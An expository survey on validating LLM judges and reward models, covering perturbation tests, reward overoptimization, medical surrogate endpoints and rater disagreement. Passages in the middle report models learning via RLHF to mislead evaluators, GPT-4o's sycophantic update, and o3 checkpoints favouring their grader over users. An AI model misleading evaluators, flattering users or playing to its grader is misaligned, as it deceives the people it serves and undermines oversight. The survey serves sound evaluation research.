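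Deleting a hedge such as "may" leaves a fluent sentence, but people who had the evidence and a single question to answer still confirmed 83% of the hedge deletions as overclaims. A judge that misses these deletions is a poor check on honesty because it will often give a hedged answer and an overconfident one the same verdict.

The judges varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 reacting to 56.1% of the meaningful edits and Llama 4 Scout to 9.3%. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so the averages probably understate what the strongest judges of 2026 can do. The study covers four domains but doesn't report results for each one, and it edits only scientific claims.

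A researcher can also keep the answer and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the grading criteria for 1,000 health conversations, on the assumption that the judge should then reverse every verdict. The judge reversed 16.8% of its verdicts on answers from Gemma and 32.2% on answers from LLaMA. Even a correct judge might not reverse every verdict, because an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". But such cases would have to be very common to explain rates this low.

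### Stability and sensitivity as separate figures

Chen and colleagues describe each judge by two coordinates. If $J(x)$ is the verdict on a text $x$ and $Tx$ is the edited text, they are

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \text{ for harmless edits}, \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \text{ for meaningful edits.}$$

$S$ measures stability and $R$ measures sensitivity. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Both judges are useless, but the average of $S$ and $R$ is 0.5 for each. A high value of either measure guarantees nothing about the other.

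The paper's conclusion that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one is slightly too strong. The sum $S + R - 1$ is 0 for both useless judges and 0.264 for the average judge in the study, so it does separate them. However, the sum would also be 0.264 for a judge with the average judge's two figures, $S = 0.945$ and $R = 0.319$, swapped. The average judge overlooks most overclaims, while the swapped judge would catch nearly all of them but change its verdict after most harmless rewordings. A developer needs both figures to know which problem to fix.

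Moving the cutoff can also raise one coordinate while lowering the other. A judge may look more sensitive only because its cutoff makes it less stable, so researchers should compare judges at similar values of $S$.

### Reference labels that surface features predict

Chen and colleagues also trained simple predictors of the labels that researchers use to validate judges. The predictors used either an answer's length, counts of punctuation, digits and similar features, or short sequences of characters. The best predictor matched the label in 54.7% of answer pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in the human votes of MT-Bench. Guessing would match 50%. The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings instead of pairs, and the best predictor's kappa there was only 0.07.

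Trying to remove one surface cue can create another. RewardBench was designed to keep judges from succeeding by preferring longer answers, but always choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of its released pairs.

These results make a moderate agreement score less informative. On MT-Bench, the surface predictor's 67.4% is more than halfway from guessing to the 81% agreement between two raters, although the two figures come from somewhat different selections of votes. Matching 67% of the votes is therefore no evidence that a judge assesses content. GPT-4 matched 85%, so it probably used more than surface features, but the agreement rate can't show how much of its success came from them. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the best surface predictor's score next to the judge's.

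Their claim that high agreement is evidence only of stability is too strong, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would be stable but would match only about half of a balanced set of pairs.

The 67.4% may overstate the problem. Short character sequences include whole words, so the predictor could use some of the content. It may also have learned to recognize the style of particular models. Because the models in MT-Bench differ so much in quality, a predictor that recognized GPT-4's style would predict many votes correctly for a fairly good reason. The predictors also learned from labels in the same set, which an ordinary judge has not seen. In the two cases where the researchers could apply a predictor to a different set, kappa was only 0.16 and 0.11.

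### Legitimate preferences for form

People may have good reasons to care about form. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may be more complete. In the preference votes used by *JudgeSense* (2026), people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. If they were right to do so, a judge that also favors longer answers is working as intended, and a surface predictor succeeds because form is part of quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their data whether this is true for MT-Bench.

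Showing the edited answers to people gives better evidence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models and three language-model judges rated the same pairs. The reward models differed from the human majority on about 15% of the list pairs but on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. The language-model judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

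The defense therefore works well for lists but poorly for jargon, vagueness and flattery. The rates of disagreement can mislead, though, because if people are evenly split on a feature for no consistent reason, any judge will differ from their majority about half the time. Comparing how often people and judges choose the edited answer is more informative, and for flattery that comparison is evidence against the judges.

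### The choice of what an edit should do

Each of these experiments depends on someone deciding whether an edit should change the score. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant decided themselves that an apology in front of a harmful answer doesn't make it safer. This is reasonable, but they didn't ask their raters to compare the edited answers. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) used fixed rules instead of human ratings, treating an answer as worse whenever a program had cut its last sentences or shuffled its order. But cutting the end of a rambling answer could improve it, and the judge would then lose points for preferring the shorter version.

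Asking people to check the edits reduces this problem but can leave some biases untested. Chen and colleagues planned two harmless edits that added length, but their annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra words changed the claim. One annotator thought that describing something more precisely also changed what the sentence claimed about it. The researchers dropped both edits, so their 94.5% stability figure doesn't cover the tendency to favor longer text, one of the most widely reported biases of judges.

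Using a model to decide which edits to keep can hide the weakness under study. In an earlier version of the procedure, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if the checking model classified it as making the claim broader. The model rejected all 12 strength edits that they had verified, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. With that filter, the test would have contained only edits that a model already recognizes as broadening the claim.

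The edits are also artificial. Few real answers apologize for refusing and then comply in full, and a model that rewrites a text to add jargon may also alter its rhythm or accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the second problem by rewriting each answer twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Even an edit that changes nothing else shows only that a feature can change a verdict. How often it does so in practice depends on how common the feature is and whether some models use it more than others. If two models hedge equally often, a judge that ignores hedges may still rank them correctly.

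## What happens when models are trained or selected on the score

Researchers usually validate a score on outputs that weren't optimized for it. When a developer trains a model on the score, or generates many answers and keeps the one that scores highest, the outputs move toward whatever the score rewards, even where the score is wrong. The correlation with human ratings measured beforehand may not hold for these outputs.

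### A worked example of selection

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is $s = x + e$, where the error $e$ is independent of quality and equally variable. The correlation between score and quality is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, which most researchers would consider a good result. If $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the chosen answer has on average

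$$s = \sqrt{2}\,m_n, \qquad x = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Half of the apparent gain is error, but quality still rises with $n$. In the last column of the table, one answer in 1,000 also has a flaw that gives it a score of 10 although its true quality is −3.

| Answers to choose from | Average score, random error only | True quality, random error only | True quality, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
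| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

The flaw lowers the correlation across all answers only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67, and a validation sample of 300 answers would contain no flawed answers about three-quarters of the time. But when the program chooses from 1,000 answers, it picks a flawed one 63% of the time. Tests of adversarial prompts inflate their success rates in the same way when they count a success if any of many attempts produces a flagged answer.

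Even without the flaw, the score predicts quality less well among the answers it selects. Among answers that each had the highest score in a set of 100, the correlation between score and quality is only 0.39, because their scores are similar.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) separate two problems that errors in the score can cause. Independent, normally distributed error makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, but can't make it fall. If quality falls, some other kind of error is responsible, most likely on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

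### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are markers such as blood pressure or tumor size that a trial measures in place of an outcome such as survival. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial of two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

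A medical marker can predict an outcome because both have the same cause, such as heart damage. A treatment that changes the marker doesn't necessarily repair the damage, and it may do harm of its own. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for language models. If informative answers tend to be long, length will correlate with quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

To validate a surrogate endpoint, researchers therefore need trials of several treatments as well as a correlation across patients. They use the trials to check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The equivalent for an automatic score is to optimize several models against it and have people rate the models' outputs.

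### Toxicity scores after filtering

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment of this kind at DeepMind. The researchers tried to make a language model less toxic as measured by Perspective API, a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on online comments. One method removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training text. Another steered the model away from toxic wording as it generated text. A third generated up to four continuations of each prompt and stopped when one passed a separate classifier, so that Perspective would not be used both to select texts and to score them.

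Filtering greatly improved the automatic results. Without it, 87% of toxic prompts led to at least one of 25 continuations with a Perspective score above 0.5. With the strictest filtering of both training text and output, 8% did.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from every version of the model. They oversampled texts with high scores and weighted the averages to correct for this. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic on average, and versions with lower automatic scores mostly received lower human toxicity ratings, so Perspective still worked fairly well for comparing versions.

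Perspective worked much less well for individual texts with high scores. Raters considered most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 after strong filtering to be harmless. The table shows the rank correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings within each score range, for the original model and for one trained on the most strictly filtered text.

| Perspective score | Toxic prompts, original model | Toxic prompts, filtered model | Other prompts, original model | Other prompts, filtered model |
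|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.75–1 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.33 |

The correlation fell sharply only in the top range, and for non-toxic prompts it was already negative there. The sampling plan put only about 45 of each model's 300 texts in that range, so the drop from 0.65 to 0.13 may be partly due to chance.

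Any successful reduction in toxicity would somewhat increase the share of a classifier's flags that are false alarms, because fewer texts would be toxic. But filtering also left behind texts that the classifier tends to misjudge. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% of the filtered model's.

The filtered model also became worse at predicting text in general, which the toxicity score couldn't measure. The decline was greater for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African-American English. Raters saw almost no difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the continuations were. People who rate one continuation at a time can't easily notice which subjects a model handles badly.

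### Fitted curves for reward models

Tracking quality throughout optimization would take many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and used the large model's scores as the measure of true quality.

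They expressed the amount of optimization as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimized model's distribution of answers has moved from the original's. For best-of-n sampling it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With quality set to 0 at the start, these curves fit the results for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning, respectively:

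$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ describes how fast it erodes, but their values differ between the two methods. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, even though the smaller reward model's scores keep rising.

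Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$, on data they had not used to choose it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The formulas also suggest that if developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each, final quality would be $\beta d \ln k$ higher than with a single round. This assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

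*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. A simple quadratic in $d$ fit these curves about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

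Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$ used to train the reward model. In their theoretical model, where true quality has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of all possible answers suits any one prompt, the improvement can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

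Further optimization is therefore useless without more comparisons, and more comparisons raise the peak gain only slowly. If the peak gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 25%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99% of the variation in the peak for the smallest reward model. A curve based on $\ln M$ did equally well for that model but slightly worse for the two larger ones. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

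None of these three studies measured quality with human ratings. A large reward model may make mistakes similar to those of the smaller models trained on its labels, so optimization against real human preferences could go wrong earlier or in other ways.

### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

Developers want to know which reward model will train the best assistant without training an assistant with each one. Benchmarks such as RewardBench are useful for this only if a reward model's accuracy on them predicts how well an assistant optimized with it will perform.

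Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it works for selecting answers and for training. First, they used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. Then they used each of 17 reward models to train the same assistant by reinforcement learning. Reward models with very low scores tended to produce poor assistants, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest scorers did worse because their developers had started from a different base model than the assistant's.

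RewardBench 2 is therefore a good guide for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling, but for training it can do little more than rule out the worst ones. Both results rest mostly on scores for tasks such as math, coding and factual questions, so neither shows that people would prefer the resulting answers.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained copies of one model with different reward models, then compared the trained models using human votes on Chatbot Arena. Among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork reward models, found a milder version of this problem. As scores on RewardBench rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, 16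 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

Frick and colleagues designed a benchmark, PPE, to be closer to actual training. One part has 16,038 human choices from Chatbot Arena. The other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from the same model, and a program checked whether each answer was correct. Researchers can use these answers to test how well a reward model chooses as the number of options grows. On a set of coding problems, many reward models began to choose worse answers when they had more options. Accuracy also varied by subject. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward preferred the correct answer in 70% of pairs on general knowledge but only 49% of pairs on those coding problems, which is no better than guessing.

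The evidence that a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of using it is weakest for personal preferences. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built pairs of good answers in which only one met a particular user's needs. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs and again by the results of using them. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. *Personalized RewardBench* calls accuracy on its benchmark a faithful predictor. However, a random ranking of six models would reach a correlation of at least 0.26 about one time in three, and at least 0.37 about one time in four.

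One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, accounts for most of the mismatch. It came last on the benchmark, with an average accuracy of about 54%, but second in both tests of its use. Conversely, assistants trained with two more accurate reward models, which averaged about 66% and 67% on the benchmark, scored below the untrained model. Ma and colleagues had removed the usual penalty for moving far from the original model, which probably made such failures more likely.

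This study used a model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to judge success. The judge agreed with human raters on which answer was better in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but Ma and colleagues had built those pairs to differ clearly in how well they met the user's needs. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge scored the trained models' outputs.

### Why accuracy is not enough

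*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of selection better than the results of training. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that always orders answers correctly is the best possible one for that purpose. Reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between scores. If the answers a model is likely to give all get nearly the same reward, the scores provide little signal for training.

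Reward variance is the variance of the rewards for the answers that the model in training gives to a prompt. Suppose the model gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both have perfect accuracy, but the first has 1,600 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on training time that grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so the limit is about 12 times higher for the second reward model. Multiplying the second model's rewards by 40 would give it the same variance as the first, but rescaling would not help a reward model whose rewards differ mainly among answers that the model in training almost never gives.

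Reward variance depends on the assistant as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one assistant may be a poor choice for another. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score can't reflect this.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, again using a reward model in place of people to judge true quality. They trained five reward models and built a sixth that ordered all answers correctly but gave them similar scores. After one pass through the training prompts, true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the assistant's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation with accuracy is not a general rule.

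High variance does not guarantee good results either. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match. Over longer training, true quality can also level off or fall while the reward keeps rising. Accuracy then matters more, because more accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit.

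### Training on human approval

Making a score agree better with human ratings can't solve the problem if people approve wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per item to judge whether the answers were correct. After training, evaluators were more likely to approve the models' answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 points on the programming problems.

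In such a case, an automatic score could agree with evaluators as well after training as it did before, yet become a worse guide to correctness. Detecting this requires a way to check correctness that doesn't rely on the evaluators. Wen and colleagues had one because the reading questions had known answers and the programs could be tested. Their evaluators had little time, so experts with more time might have been harder to mislead.

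Training can also greatly magnify a slight preference among raters. Suppose people prefer a flattering answer to an otherwise equal one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. Ideally, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and then rescales the probabilities, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. If 10% of the original model's answers were flattering, 45% of the trained model's would be.

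In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that, among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this might have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

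Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small comparison seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. It later called this the wrong decision. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much the users' ratings contributed to the sycophancy. Still, the episode shows that users' votes and standard tests can both be favorable when a model has a serious fault that neither was designed to detect.

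A model may also learn to please whatever grades it. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They taught each checkpoint that its grader favored one kind of behavior and its users or developers favored another, then observed which it followed. Later checkpoints followed the grader more often. The run included no safety training, so the result may not hold for released models. But if a model behaves this way, good ratings from its grader are weak evidence of how it will treat users who want something else.

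## Disagreement among the human raters

The studies so far mostly compare an automatic score with one human label per item, usually a majority vote or an average. The raters often disagree, and how much weight the label deserves depends on why they disagree.

### Causes of disagreement

Suppose five people judge whether a chatbot's advice on fasting is harmful, and three say it is. The other two may have overlooked a dangerous sentence, or they may think adults should be free to take the risk. It's also possible that the instructions don't specify whether advice without a warning counts as harmful. The majority label is "harmful" in every case, but each cause of disagreement needs a different response.

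| Cause | If the same person rates the item again | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | The rating often changes | More ratings per item |
| Ambiguous instructions | The rating usually stays the same until someone clarifies the instructions | Clearer instructions |
| Different views | The rating usually stays the same, even with clear instructions | Reporting the spread of ratings, or each group's ratings separately |

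Collecting more ratings doesn't resolve a real difference of view. With 100 raters, 60 might still call a piece of advice harmful and 40 call it harmless. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) therefore treats disagreement caused by carelessness or unclear guidelines as noise to remove, and disagreement caused by differences in belief or experience as signal to record. These causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways.

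A single label from each person can't separate these causes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true value, $\beta_j$ the error due to the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ the annotator's lasting tendencies and $\sigma_{ijt}$ a momentary lapse. If someone labels "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true one day and false the next, the change is a lapse. If one annotator always labels a medical claim true and another always labels it false, lapses are an unlikely explanation. But the claim may be ambiguous, or one annotator may lack medical knowledge. To find out which, researchers need many annotators and many items, because an ambiguous claim will divide many annotators, while an annotator without medical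 knowledge will get many medical claims wrong.

Annotators can also review their labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), they labeled how pairs of sentences relate, then checked their own labels and one another's. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after peer review. Removing rejected labels tends to raise agreement, and peers may have rejected some unusual but defensible readings. Still, the fact that annotators rejected some of their own labels is good evidence that some of the original disagreement was error.

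Much of the disagreement about helpfulness seems to come from taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has 10,000 answer pairs, each rated by four annotators. Annotators preferred different answers in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where all preferences were slight. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and assigned each one or more causes. Over 75% involved things like style or an unclear request. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample, and errors in the answers were a cause in 14%. In the HelpSteer2 sample, the figures were 44% for length and 24% for errors.

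These figures may understate how often raters disagreed because of carelessness. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can attribute a disagreement to taste when it came from a rater's mistake. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

Merging the ratings removes such disagreement from a reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on merged HelpSteer2 ratings. When annotators agreed on which answer was better, the model's scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was still 1.34 points.

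### The ceiling set by noisy ratings

Suppose for now that all disagreement is random error. Rater $j$ gives item $i$ the rating $X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$, where $T_i$ is the average that a very large panel would give. Two raters' ratings have only $T$ in common, so the correlation between them equals the reliability of a single rating:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

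Averaging $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the average then follows from the Spearman-Brown formula:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}.$$

A perfect predictor outputs $T$ itself. Its correlation with the average rating is the ceiling:

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k}} = \sqrt{\rho_k}.$$

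If a single rating has a reliability of 0.50, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of $1.5/2 = 0.75$, and an automatic score can correlate with that mean at no more than $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.87. A fourth, equally noisy rater would correlate with the mean at $\sqrt{0.50 \times 0.75}$, or 0.61.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.50 |
| One rater with the mean of three others | 0.61 |
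| A perfect predictor with the mean of three raters | 0.87 |

A program can therefore exceed the agreement between two people, which is a low standard when researchers compare the program with an average rating. In this example, a judge that correlates at 0.50 with the mean of three raters "matches human agreement" but has twice the error variance of a single rater.

*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) compared human and automatic scores on real essays by English learners. Averaged over six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, the weighted kappa between two human raters was 0.50. A standard scoring model exceeded this, reaching 0.54 against the average of the two ratings. But another human rater would be expected to reach 0.58 against the same average, and a perfect model 0.82.

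Researchers can report both a typical rater's correlation with the other raters' average and the estimated correlation of a perfect model, as Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) do in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. They describe both figures as ceilings, but only the perfect model's correlation is a ceiling.

### Correction for rater noise

The standard correction divides a program's correlation with the average rating by the ceiling. In the example above, a judge with a correlation of 0.61 gets a corrected value of 0.71. This estimates how closely the judge would match the average of an unlimited number of similar raters.

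Real datasets often have more ratings for some items than for others, and people disagree more about some items. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a formula for the ceiling that allows for both:

$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the average rating of item $i$, $m_i$ the number of ratings and $s_i^2$ their variance. The formula subtracts the part of the variance that comes from rater noise. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with three ratings each.

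The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between the averages of two similar panels. To test this, Cumlin split the raters in each of four datasets into two halves and predicted the correlation between the halves from one half alone. On a set of film ratings, the predicted correlation was 0.734 and the actual one was 0.728. The largest error was on a set of speech ratings, where the predicted correlation was 0.258 and the actual one was 0.297.

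The ceiling can help explain why a program does badly on some items. A program that rates speech quality had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings across 2,500 clips, where the ceiling was 0.95. For clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling was 0.70. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 and 0.56, so noisier ratings explain only part of the drop.

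The correction assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose all raters like confident wording, which is unrelated to quality. If true quality, this shared liking and each rater's own error all have a variance of 1, two raters' scores correlate at 0.67, and the estimated ceiling for the mean of three raters is 0.93. A program that measured quality perfectly would correlate with that mean at only 0.65, and correction would raise this to 0.71. A program that also rewarded confident wording as much as the raters do would correlate at 0.93, and correction would raise this to 1.

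Uto acknowledges that the real ceiling may be lower than the estimate if raters share a bias. Splitting one panel in half can't detect such a bias, because both halves have it.

### Items on which people agree

An overall agreement figure combines items that human raters agreed on with items they disputed. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Beyond Correlation*. One test used about 10,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. For each pair, five people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labeled each pair 20 times, and its most common answer was used as its label.

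| Number of people who chose the most common label | Share of pairs | Alpha among the people | Alpha between the human majority and the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems to agree with people overall as well as they agree with each other, but only because of the pairs people disputed. When all five people agreed, the judge chose a different label 11% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that judges seem to match human majorities largely because the data contain disputed items. For example, when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin flip always matches one of them, so it agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

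Part of the pattern in the table is unavoidable. Sorting pairs by human agreement guarantees that alpha among people is 1 in the top group and low in the bottom group. The last column also uses the human majority label, which is less noisy than one person's label. Even a good judge that made a few mistakes would therefore do worse than people on the clearest pairs and better on the most disputed ones. The judge's error rate on unanimous pairs is more informative, because those labels are the least likely to be careless.

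For helpfulness, there is little data for the same analysis. Elangovan and colleagues report results for three pairings of models from MT-Bench, using only comparisons with at least three human votes. GPT-4 matched the human votes in 40 of the 51 comparisons where they were unanimous (78%), somewhat better than its 70% on all 126 comparisons.

The way a judge uses the rating scale can also lower its agreement with humans on clear items. On the 12% of SummEval summaries that three experts rated the same for coherence, Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.35 with the experts, compared with 0.55 on the most disputed summaries. Yet its rank correlation was slightly higher on the unanimous ones, at 0.62 versus 0.57. A likely reason is that Mistral never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5 on the five-point scale, and people tend to agree most at those ends. The experts' median rating was 5 for over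 24% of the summaries.

Elangovan and colleagues propose an additional measure that doesn't reduce the human ratings to a single correct answer. It compares the spread of human and machine ratings in four steps:

1. Group the items by their median human rating.
2. In each group $r$, find the share of all human ratings at each point on the scale, $P_r^h$, and the share of all machine ratings, $P_r^m$.
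3. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.
4. Average the results over the groups, weighted by group size.

With $Q_r$ as the average of the two distributions, $|B_r|$ as the number of items in group $r$ and $n$ as the total number of items, the measure is

$$JS_b = \sum_r \frac{|B_r|}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(P_r^h \,\|\, Q_r) + \mathrm{KL}(P_r^m \,\|\, Q_r)\Big].$$

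Suppose that, for a group of items with a median of 4, 20% of people's ratings were 3s, 60% were 4s and 20% were 5s. A judge that always gives a 4 has a divergence of 0.24 in this group, while one that gives each rating as often as people do has a divergence of 0, even if it assigns the ratings to the wrong items. The divergence can therefore be low despite serious errors on individual items, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend also reporting agreement separately for clear and disputed items.

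### Forced choices between reasonable answers

Raters usually have to choose one label, even when they think more than one is reasonable. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), this can lead researchers to select a poor LLM judge. The problem arises when people and a judge would accept the same labels but choose different ones.

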